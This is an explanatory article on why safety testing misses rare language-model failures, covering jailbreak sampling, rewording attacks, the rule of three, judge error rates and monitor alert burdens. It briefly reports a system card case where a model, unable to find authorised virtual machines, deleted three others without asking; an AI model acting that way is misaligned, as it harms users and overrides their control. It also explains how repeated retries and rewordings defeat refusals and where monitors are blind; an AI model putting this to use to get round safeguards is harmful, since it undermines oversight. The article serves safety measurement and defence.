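# Rare safety failures in language models: why testing misses them and why regressions are hard to measure

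## Jailbreaks, policy evasion and how a model is tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a prompt, which is a message from a user or another program. Developers give their models safety rules, for example against helping to build weapons, and train the models to refuse requests that break those rules. The training works most of the time. A tail failure is a violation that occurs in a very small share of requests or answers. Such failures matter because deployed models process billions of prompts every day, while a typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

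### One prompt, many answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who send the same prompt can therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values give less likely tokens a better chance. Even at zero, the answers can differ because of hardware effects in graphics chips that run many calculations at once, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) explains.

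Whether a model refuses also depends on random sampling, often of the first few tokens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the open model Qwen 2.5 refused 91 harmful prompts when the software always chose the most likely token, and 87 of those refusals began with the same short apology. At temperature 2, well above normal use, 43% of the answers to the refused prompts departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal. An answer that departs from the usual opening isn't necessarily harmful, but it can become so.

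Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the effect at ordinary temperatures, from 0 to 1. Four small open models each received 876 harmful prompts 20 times, and another model labeled the answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Between 18 and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. Some of this variation came from the labeling itself, because identical answers sometimes received different labels. Many changes were also only between refusal and partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, 11.4% of prompts still switched between refusal and full compliance. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to those.

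The same thing happens in larger models, though less often. Jones and colleagues, working with Claude models from 2024, found prompts that the model usually refused but occasionally answered with useful instructions. They describe each prompt by its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For many prompts, this probability was below 0.01 but not zero. If it is 0.01, a tester who sends the prompt ten times will see ten refusals about 90% of the time.

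### Attacks, evasions and accidents

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are defences around the model, separate from its training. Many are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and can block a request or an answer.

Suppose a bookshop's chat assistant must not reveal how novels end. One customer jailbreaks it by writing a message that convinces it the rule no longer applies, and gets the ending. Another customer uses policy evasion, which means obtaining forbidden help through requests that do not look like violations. She never asks for the ending. Over several days she asks who inherits the house and which characters return in the sequel, and she works out the murderer from answers that each look innocent.

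The meaning of "policy evasion" varies between sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, raises the concern that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole, but does not use the term. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of how models that act on images handle household hazards, "evasion" means vague wording that leaves the dangerous object unnamed. The strongest models still found the object in the picture. With vague wording, they refused 92 to 100% of the scenes they had refused under plain wording, while the weaker Kimi K3 refused only 17% of its own. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) uses "policy" to mean an organisation's own rules, such as a ban on requests for session cookies, which users may break openly.

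Other failures involve no attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) discusses people in distress, who very occasionally receive an answer that the company considers unsafe for them.

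Unlike an ordinary user, someone who wants a forbidden answer will rephrase and retry until something works. A count of failures in everyday traffic is therefore a fair guide to how often a model fails by accident, but it doesn't reliably show what a determined person could get from it.

### Three ways to be rare

Prevalence is the share of real messages or conversations in which a violation occurs. For failures that happen within a single answer, it is a sum over all prompts:

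prevalence = Σ q(x) · p(x)

Here q(x) is the share of messages that consist of prompt x, and p(x) is that prompt's elicitation probability. A failure can be rare because few people send the prompt, or because few answers to it are harmful.

Suppose one message in a million contains a certain odd request, and the model always answers it harmfully. Suppose another request makes up one message in ten thousand, and the model answers it harmfully one time in a hundred. Each produces one violation per million messages. A tester who thinks of the odd request will expose the problem on the first try, so a wider range of prompts helps find it. The more common request may well be in the test already, recorded as refused, and only repeated sampling will reveal the failure. Drawing messages at random from real traffic rarely finds either failure. OpenAI replays past conversations through new models to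 estimate how they will behave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

A failure can also be rare because the attack that causes it is reliable but hard to find. Then p(x) is close to one, and q(x) is zero only because nobody knows what to type. The most serious case is a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI considers it likely that some exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them hard to find. It reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for them before releasing GPT-5.6. Prevalence is a poor measure of how dangerous such a failure is, because it stays at zero until someone finds the attack and then rises as the attack spreads.

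### From evaluation set to incident review

Developers look for failures at several points in a model's life, and OpenAI's published documents cover the whole sequence.

Testing begins with an evaluation set, a fixed collection of prompts. OpenAI's main safety set consists of difficult conversations representative of real use, built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI runs it on the model without the surrounding safeguards and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI noted that by the time of ChatGPT agent in 2025, recent models scored almost perfectly on an older, easier set, so it no longer showed small changes in safety. An evaluation set measures how a model handles the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

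In red teaming, people or other models search for new jailbreaks. Testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that a judge decides they achieved within a stated number of tries. The rate depends on how many tries they get. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model facing n attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The testers' access also matters. Four outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra with feedback on which layer of the defences had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers, many of whom could read the model's working notes and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploiting security flaws, and the company added mitigations. Red teaming can prove that an attack exists, but a failure to find one reflects the testers and their budget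 as much as the model.

Both kinds of test rely on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a violation. A judge usually works from the request, the answer and a written rule, and can be wrong. When one version of GPT-5.2 scored below its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the judge.

The results then go to the people who decide on release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee provides oversight. The group reviews a written report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but neither report includes failures that testers missed.

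After release, the safeguards run on live traffic. For GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier scans messages for biology and cybersecurity content and passes any it finds to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. This system covers every conversation, which no test before release can do, but only for topics the company has built classifiers for. If the fast classifier misses a message, the slower model never receives it.

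Monitoring looks for patterns across conversations and accounts. It has the best chance of catching policy evasion spread over many innocent requests, and it can measure prevalence directly. But OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by the model cannot link certain requests from software developers into one history, because those requests carry no lasting identifier. OpenAI also reported that when it tried out GPT-5.1 on a limited group of users, bad answers in sensitive conversations were so uncommon that the measurements had wide error bars.

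Incident review starts from a single known failure. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, reports come from automated monitoring, staff and users, and a team then establishes cause, scope and impact. Reviewers learn a lot about that failure but little about how many similar ones went unreported, and they may be unable to reproduce it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses the problem of reproduction with a tool that records an agent's run and later replays chosen parts of it while new code runs live. In a trial on six recorded failures, with simulated models, the replays failed on faulty code and passed on corrected code every time. However, if the model's answer comes from the recording, the replay tests only the software around the model, not whether the model would give that answer again.

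### Why a failed test means less than it used to

A regression is a behaviour that is worse in a new version than in the version it replaces. Programmers have long guarded against regressions by rerunning a collection of tests after every change. A test for a calendar program might check that the day after 28 February 2028 is 29 February. The program gives the same output every time, so if the test passed yesterday and fails today, a change made in between broke it. In traditional software, one failing test is enough to indicate a bug (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*). Programmers call tests that both pass and fail on unchanged code flaky, and try to get rid of them.

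Model developers have adopted regression suites, which are sets of past failures and standard tests that they rerun on each new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends freezing such a suite and checking each new version for weakened refusals rather than identical wording, since the exact wording will differ between versions. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions.

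When a model's answers are sampled, any test can pass on one run and fail on the next. If a suite contains 500 old jailbreaks, and each still works on the current model one time in fifty, a single run will produce about ten failures. A second run on the same model will produce about ten more, nearly all on different prompts. Someone reading these as ordinary software tests would conclude that ten bugs had been fixed and ten new ones introduced, although the model hadn't changed. If one jailbreak then becomes five times more likely to work in the next version, succeeding one time in ten, a test that tries it once will still pass 90% of the time.

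Individual answers also change between versions for reasons other than chance. Ma and colleagues compared successive versions of the now-retired GPT-3.5 on labelling toxic comments at temperature zero. When an update raised overall accuracy, it nearly always made at least one previously correct label wrong. They proposed testing groups of related cases, called slices, instead of individual cases, and flagging a regression only when a group's average falls by more than a set amount. *CASPER* (2026) automates this approach.

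Average scores work well for detecting changes in common failures. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with a customer-service agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update to the model. A few hundred tickets would reveal a drop of that size. If the rate of harmful answers rises from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, the risk has also doubled, but a few hundred prompts will most likely produce no failures before or after the change, so a test of that size is unlikely to detect it.

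## Why a clean test result says little about rare failures

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses all of them. A model that answers one such request in 10,000 harmfully would pass the same test about nine times in ten. A clean result rules out only high failure rates. By the statistical "rule of three", zero failures in 1,000 randomly sampled requests puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3 in 1,000.

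### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws requests at random from some large collection, and the model answers each one harmfully with probability p. The chance that it handles one request safely is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent requests safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

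Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would give about 3,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 0.46%.

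The rule comes from medicine, where a small trial without complications does not prove that the treatment never causes them. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that medical researchers have long argued for publishing an upper bound on the risk in such cases. Engineers who test aircraft and driverless cars have the same statistical problem.

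Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to public safety tests for language models. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that passes all of them could still fail on one similar prompt in 174. The largest of the eight sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to one in 701. Kaur also calculated how often a flawed model would pass tests of various sizes without a single failure:

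| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test the size of AdvBench will almost always expose a model that fails one time in 100, but almost never one that fails one time in 10,000.

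Kaur uses these numbers to argue against dismissing safety tests altogether. A tester might think a model is equally likely to fail on one prompt in 100 or one in 200. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%, so the test is very informative. If the two candidates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result only lowers the probability of the higher rate to about 43%. If they are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, it stays at almost exactly 50%. A single failure would be far more informative in that last case, raising the probability of the higher rate to about 67%.

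### Small rates and billions of messages

If each of n messages has an independent chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected number is np. The two are easy to confuse. With a million messages and a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. On some days there would be two or three, and on others none.

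*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 2.627 billion messages a day in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At that volume, a failure rate of one per million messages means about 2,600 failures a day. If the rate is one in a billion, there is a 93% chance of at least one failure on a given day. Even if it is one in ten billion, the chance is 23% on a given day and 84% over a week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a tester would need three billion answers without a failure, which is more than those users received in a day.

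Today's volume is almost certainly higher. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 700 million in July 2025. If each user still sends as many messages as in July 2025, the total is now about 4.4 billion a day. They may well send more, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. These counts exclude companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models.

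In these calculations, p is the prevalence across all messages, most of which ask for nothing forbidden. If one message in 10,000 were a harmful request, there would be about 263,000 a day at the 2025 volume. A model that failed on 0.3% of them, the upper bound from 1,000 clean tests, would give nearly 800 harmful answers a day.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Jones and colleagues point out that a jailbreak can fail thousands of times in testing and still work after a million attempts by users. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, there is a 99.5% chance that 5,000 test attempts will all fail.

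### Test prompts are not a random sample

The rule of three bounds the failure rate for the collection of prompts the tester drew from. The bound applies to real use only if the tester drew the prompts at random from real use. Safety testers rarely do this, because they write or select prompts they expect to be hard.

The test tends to be too pessimistic for ordinary users, because few of them send anything like its difficult prompts. A model that fails on 1% of those prompts might fail on one everyday message in a million. But the test can also be too optimistic. Suppose a model's only fault is that it gives dangerous advice about doses of one particular medicine. If the test has no questions about that medicine, the model will pass no matter how many prompts the test includes, while people who take the medicine run into the fault every day. In Kaur's formal statement of the point, a clean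 result on prompts from one distribution sets no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

Kaur also measured how alike the test prompts are, using AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts called HarmBench, and 9,089 real messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Software scored how similar the texts were in wording and meaning. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This shows that the tests differ from ordinary use, as expected for lists of harmful requests, but not whether they resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than making the existing tests bigger.

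If test prompts were drawn at random from real traffic, the bound would be valid but too loose to be useful. A thousand random messages without a failure would show that the model fails on at most 0.3% of all messages, which at the 2025 volume allows nearly eight million failures a day. Testers can probe for failures more thoroughly by using requests that few people make, but the results don't give a valid bound for everyday use. Neither approach covers attackers well, since what they try next may not resemble anything in the test or in last month's traffic.

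The rule also requires the tests to be independent, and prompts in a test set often come in families. An author writes one template and fills it in 25 ways, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per family and ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones. That would raise the upper bound from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly when the exact bound matters.

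Several answers to one prompt are related in the same way. For its report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts with at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. As Kaur notes, this gives a usable estimate of the share of prompts that can go wrong, between 0.33% and 3.09%. It doesn't give the share of answers that go wrong, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

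Published results still mix these units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' documents. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can simply serve as n in the rule of three. A published "0%" may not mean zero failures, since a developer that rounds to whole percentages would report four failures in 1,000 as 0%.

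### One answer against 10,000

Most safety tests send each prompt once or a few times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured what this misses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from the public test StrongREJECT, all plainly worded with no jailbreak, and sent them to five small open models. For each request, they collected one answer at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

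| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from five to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one to 56 for Olmo-3-7B, the newest of the five models. Olmo might still answer the other 257 requests harmfully. By the rule of three, if all 10,000 answers to a request are harmless, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

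The right-hand column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so Llama's 74% is a share of requests, not of answers. Some of the increase would have appeared with just one random sample, because the 10,000 answers were sampled randomly while the single answer was the model's most likely one.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model chooses the most likely answer, doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the small open model Gemma-3N-E4B failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero on the prompts from the study's first phase, and no temperature tested eliminated the failures.

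That study concludes that testing with few samples underestimates the risk in real use. Whether it does depends on which risk the tester wants to measure. Imagine two models, each tested on 100 prompts. One always fails on a single prompt and never on the others. The other fails one time in 100 on every prompt. Both have an average failure rate of 1%, and sampling one random answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of that average. The two models are equally risky when users each ask once and their requests are spread evenly over the prompts. But if someone keeps asking, the first model will still never help with 99 of the 100 requests, while the second will probably help with any of them within a few hundred tries.

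### Twenty-five ways to ask

A test set also contains only one wording of most requests, but users word requests in their own ways. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword each StrongREJECT request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested model. Grok-3 refused four requests on biological topics, which left 309. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each rewording. This method draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the tested model and corrects for the difference between the two versions.

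Ordinary rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability on the same request rose from one in 5,000 to 45%.

These examples show the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. Some of the lowest starting figures are also hard to trust. For example, five in a trillion is too small to check by counting answers. Some rewordings also dropped part of the original request, so the model was not always responding to quite the same question.

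A simpler experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of tiny estimates by counting harmful answers directly. The researchers took 100 of the requests and sampled 100 answers to the original wording of each and 100 to its worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is strong evidence that a result for one wording is a poor guide to how a model handles the request in general.

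### Limits of these experiments

All five models are small, and four of them date from 2024. The leading commercial models have had more safety training and run with safeguards, so the percentages almost certainly overstate how often they fail. Still, Jones and colleagues' results on Claude suggest that larger models can also fail this way, though at different rates. Angell and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write out working notes before they answer.

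The judge was a small language model, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave an unsafe answer. That is about the share of requests flagged for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge seems to have been more accurate on Olmo-3-7B, where an error rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to explain every flagged request. Still, some of the rare failures in the right-hand column may be the judge's mistakes.

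The experiments also used single messages. In a long conversation, each answer depends on what came before, so a model that refuses a request at the start might agree to it after an hour of related discussion. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each, with no failures, has run 1,000 independent tests, not 20,000. The bound is 0.3% per conversation and applies only to conversations like those tested. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes recent work that estimates the chance of a catastrophic answer somewhere in a conversation. That method needs a statistical model of how a user moves from one question to the next. The result holds only for users who behave that way, which may not include a real attacker who reads each answer before deciding what to ask.

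Less widely used languages pose a similar problem. Kaur lists translated requests among the published attacks that succeed where a plain request fails, and takes them as a sign that models sometimes learn to refuse particular wording instead of the harmful idea behind it. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries, so the range of languages a test should cover is probably growing too.

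A test can include a language but have too few prompts in it to show almost anything about the failure rate there. Suppose 1% of harmful requests are in Swahili, and the model fails on 1% of those and on no others. A random sample of 1,000 harmful requests will include about ten in Swahili, and there is a 90% chance that the model passes the whole sample. The tester would then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the overall failure rate. For Swahili alone, ten safe answers only show that the failure rate is below about 26%. Getting a separate bound of 0.3% for each of 50 languages would take 50,000 prompts.

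### Does one answer in 10,000 matter?

Failures this rare might not do any harm. Few people will ask the same question 10,000 times, and someone determined enough to do so could perhaps find the information elsewhere. Serious harm also usually requires more than one answer from the model.

This objection is weak for accidents, because they can harm people who don't make repeated attempts. If 100,000 people in distress each write to a chatbot once, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, about ten of them will receive a dangerous answer.

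Someone trying to misuse a model can persist with little effort, because a short program can send the same request over and over and discard the refusals. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the rule of three implies that about 30,000 tries give a 95% chance of getting one. Rewording the request can make the search much shorter. In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, 100 answers to the worst rewording were enough to get a harmful answer for 61 of the 100 requests. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which rewording was the worst, but could try all 25 with 100 answers each, or 2,500 answers per request.

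The attacker still has to recognise a useful answer, which is easy for code that can be tested by running it and harder for instructions that only an expert could check. A company that runs its own model may also notice an account that sends thousands of versions of one forbidden request. The company can't see those requests if the attacker runs an open model on a private computer, which is possible with all five models in the study.

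The objection is much stronger when the harm needs several rare successes in a row. Suppose a plan has three steps, and the model helps with each one only once in 10,000 tries. If the attacker can keep each success, the plan takes about 30,000 tries on average. If every refusal forces the attacker to start over, it takes about a trillion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* makes the related formal point that a clean test record limits the risk of a whole campaign only when combined with a model of how far each failed attempt sets the attacker back. A chatbot that allows unlimited retries in new conversations is close to the first case. Safeguards that close an account after a few forbidden requests push an attacker towards the second, unless opening another account is easy.

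## Why judges, reviewers and monitors are least reliable on rare failures

Taking more samples only helps if the judge can pick out the harmful answers among them. Any judge misses some violations and flags some acceptable answers. When violations are rare, there are so many acceptable answers that even a very accurate judge can wrongly flag more of them than there are violations. Monitors that scan live traffic have the same problem, and so do the people who review what the monitors flag.

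### How a judge distorts a small rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of violations it catches. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that it flags is therefore

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Statisticians have long used this relation for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges.

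Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a violation, and the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable answers. In a million answers, the judge will catch 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag about 1,000 acceptable answers. The measured rate is about 1,090 per million, eleven times the true rate. If a new version of the model halves the true rate, the judge will flag about 1,045 answers, only 4% fewer.

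The same judge does much better when failures are common:

| True rate | Measured rate | Measured rate ÷ true rate | Fall in measured rate if the true rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | 0.9 | 49% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.0 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 | 24% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 10.9 | 4% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 101 | 0.4% |

As the true rate approaches zero, the measured rate approaches the FPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates the rate when the true rate is below FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 1% in this example. Above that threshold, the judge understates the rate because it misses more violations than it falsely flags.

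Some judges have an FPR far above 0.1%. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take spoken input, compared its judge with people on 500 answers. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe answers but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, an FPR of 13.7%. It still agreed with people on 90.8% of the answers. If the same error rates held where one answer in 10,000 was unsafe, the measured rate of unsafe answers would be more than 1,000 times too high. These error rates probably wouldn't hold for ordinary traffic, where most answers are easy to recognise as safe.

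Judges can also be far better than the one in the example, at least on narrow questions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a model to look for cases where ChatGPT used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In one sample, the grader flagged only 1.7 answers per 100,000. That count includes any false flags, so the grader's FPR on that sample was at most 1.7 per 100,000.

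### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. In the example, it gives the true rate of one in 10,000 only if the FPR is exact. If the analyst assumes an FPR of 0.10% and the real figure is 0.11%, the corrected rate is about twice the true rate. If the real figure is 0.09%, the corrected rate is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, and that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge has the same error rates on each.

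Analysts estimate the error rates by having people label some of the same answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the remaining uncertainty. When violations are very rare and the judge has scored an unlimited number of answers, nearly all of it comes from the FPR:

standard error ≈ √(FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ m) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the corrected judge to estimate a true rate of one in 10,000 to within plus or minus one in 10,000, with 95% confidence, people have to label about 475,000 acceptable answers (m). But people who labelled that many randomly chosen answers would find about 47 violations, and that count alone would give a much tighter estimate than the corrected judge.

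It takes less work to have people check only the answers the judge flags. In the example, they would read 1,090 answers out of a million and confirm 90 of them, so the FPR would no longer matter. They would still need to know how many violations the judge missed, which they can't work out from the flagged answers alone.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that a company used to evaluate AI agents carrying out transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In part of the data, the judge flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true defect rate from zero flags, so the paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives no information about the true rate.

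### Judges on real attacks

Judges do especially badly on answers that jailbreaks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models and collected 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated each answer from 1 to 5, counting partial compliance and anything worse as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%.

An attack that makes many attempts benefits most from these mistakes, because each attempt is another chance of a false flag. In one comparison, the attack that retried with small random changes to the text looked the most successful, but it was the least successful once the researchers corrected for false flags.

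They also tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This result doesn't show that safety judges are unreliable in general, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and so left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. For the same reason, it can't show how many harmful answers the original judge missed. But estimates of rare failures depend on judging these doubtful, flagged answers correctly.

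*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, found the floor that the formula predicts. One judge counted 4.4% of the answers as successful jailbreaks, a stricter judge counted 0.3%, and both judges counted only 0.12%. On the 20 prompts where the model was hardest to jailbreak, the more lenient judge counted about 1.4% of the answers as successes, and almost all of these were false.

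Newer judges still disagree a great deal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) had five recent models from different companies judge the same 6,840 answers that a faster automated scorer had already flagged. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of them harmful, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful, and the other three models were between 58% and 67%. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of the five models judged it harmful, so that one lenient or strict model couldn't decide the result.

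But a vote can't correct mistakes that the judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a type of request and still contradicted the human ratings. Franco's judges are newer and larger, so they may be more accurate, but their agreement doesn't show that they are.

### Most alerts are false

For people who handle a monitor's alerts, the important number is the share of alerts that are real:

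share of alerts that are real = TPR × true rate ÷ measured rate

Suppose there are ten violations per million messages, and a monitor detects 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It will raise about 9.5 real alerts and 1,000 false ones per million messages, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Medical screening for rare diseases has the same problem. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out.

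At ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, this imaginary monitor would raise about 2.65 million alerts daily. If each took a minute to read, the company would need about 5,500 reviewers working eight hours a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the same arithmetic applies to them. A reviewer who correctly confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms would confirm between eight and nine real violations and 20 false alarms from each million messages. About 70% of the confirmed violations would therefore be mistakes. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to check whether reviewers are doing their job.

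Appeals make false alarms look rarer than they are if few wrongly suspended people appeal. Suppose the company suspends an account after every alert, and 1,000 of every 1,010 suspensions are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly suspended appeal and win, the company will reverse about 50 of those suspensions. It might conclude that about 5% of its suspensions are wrong, when the true figure is 99%. The company also can't learn from appeals about violations that the monitor missed, because those accounts were never suspended.

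A shortage of real cases also makes it harder to train a better monitor. To collect 1,000 real violations with the monitor in the example, reviewers would have to read about 106,000 alerts drawn from 105 million messages. The existing monitor already catches violations like these, so training a new monitor on them would do little to help it catch the ones the existing monitor misses.

Developers can make up for the shortage by generating artificial examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this from written rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed. A language model can turn such rules into as many examples as the developer wants, and the developer can change the rules when a new threat appears. The examples still depend on what the people who wrote the rules thought of. In later work on the same system, Anthropic researchers suggested that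 training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

### When the rule itself is unclear

The formula assumes that every answer either breaks the rule or doesn't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as an imperfect stand-in for an expert who applies the company's policy. That works well when experts would agree on the ruling, but policy evasion tends to happen near the edge of a rule, where experts might disagree.

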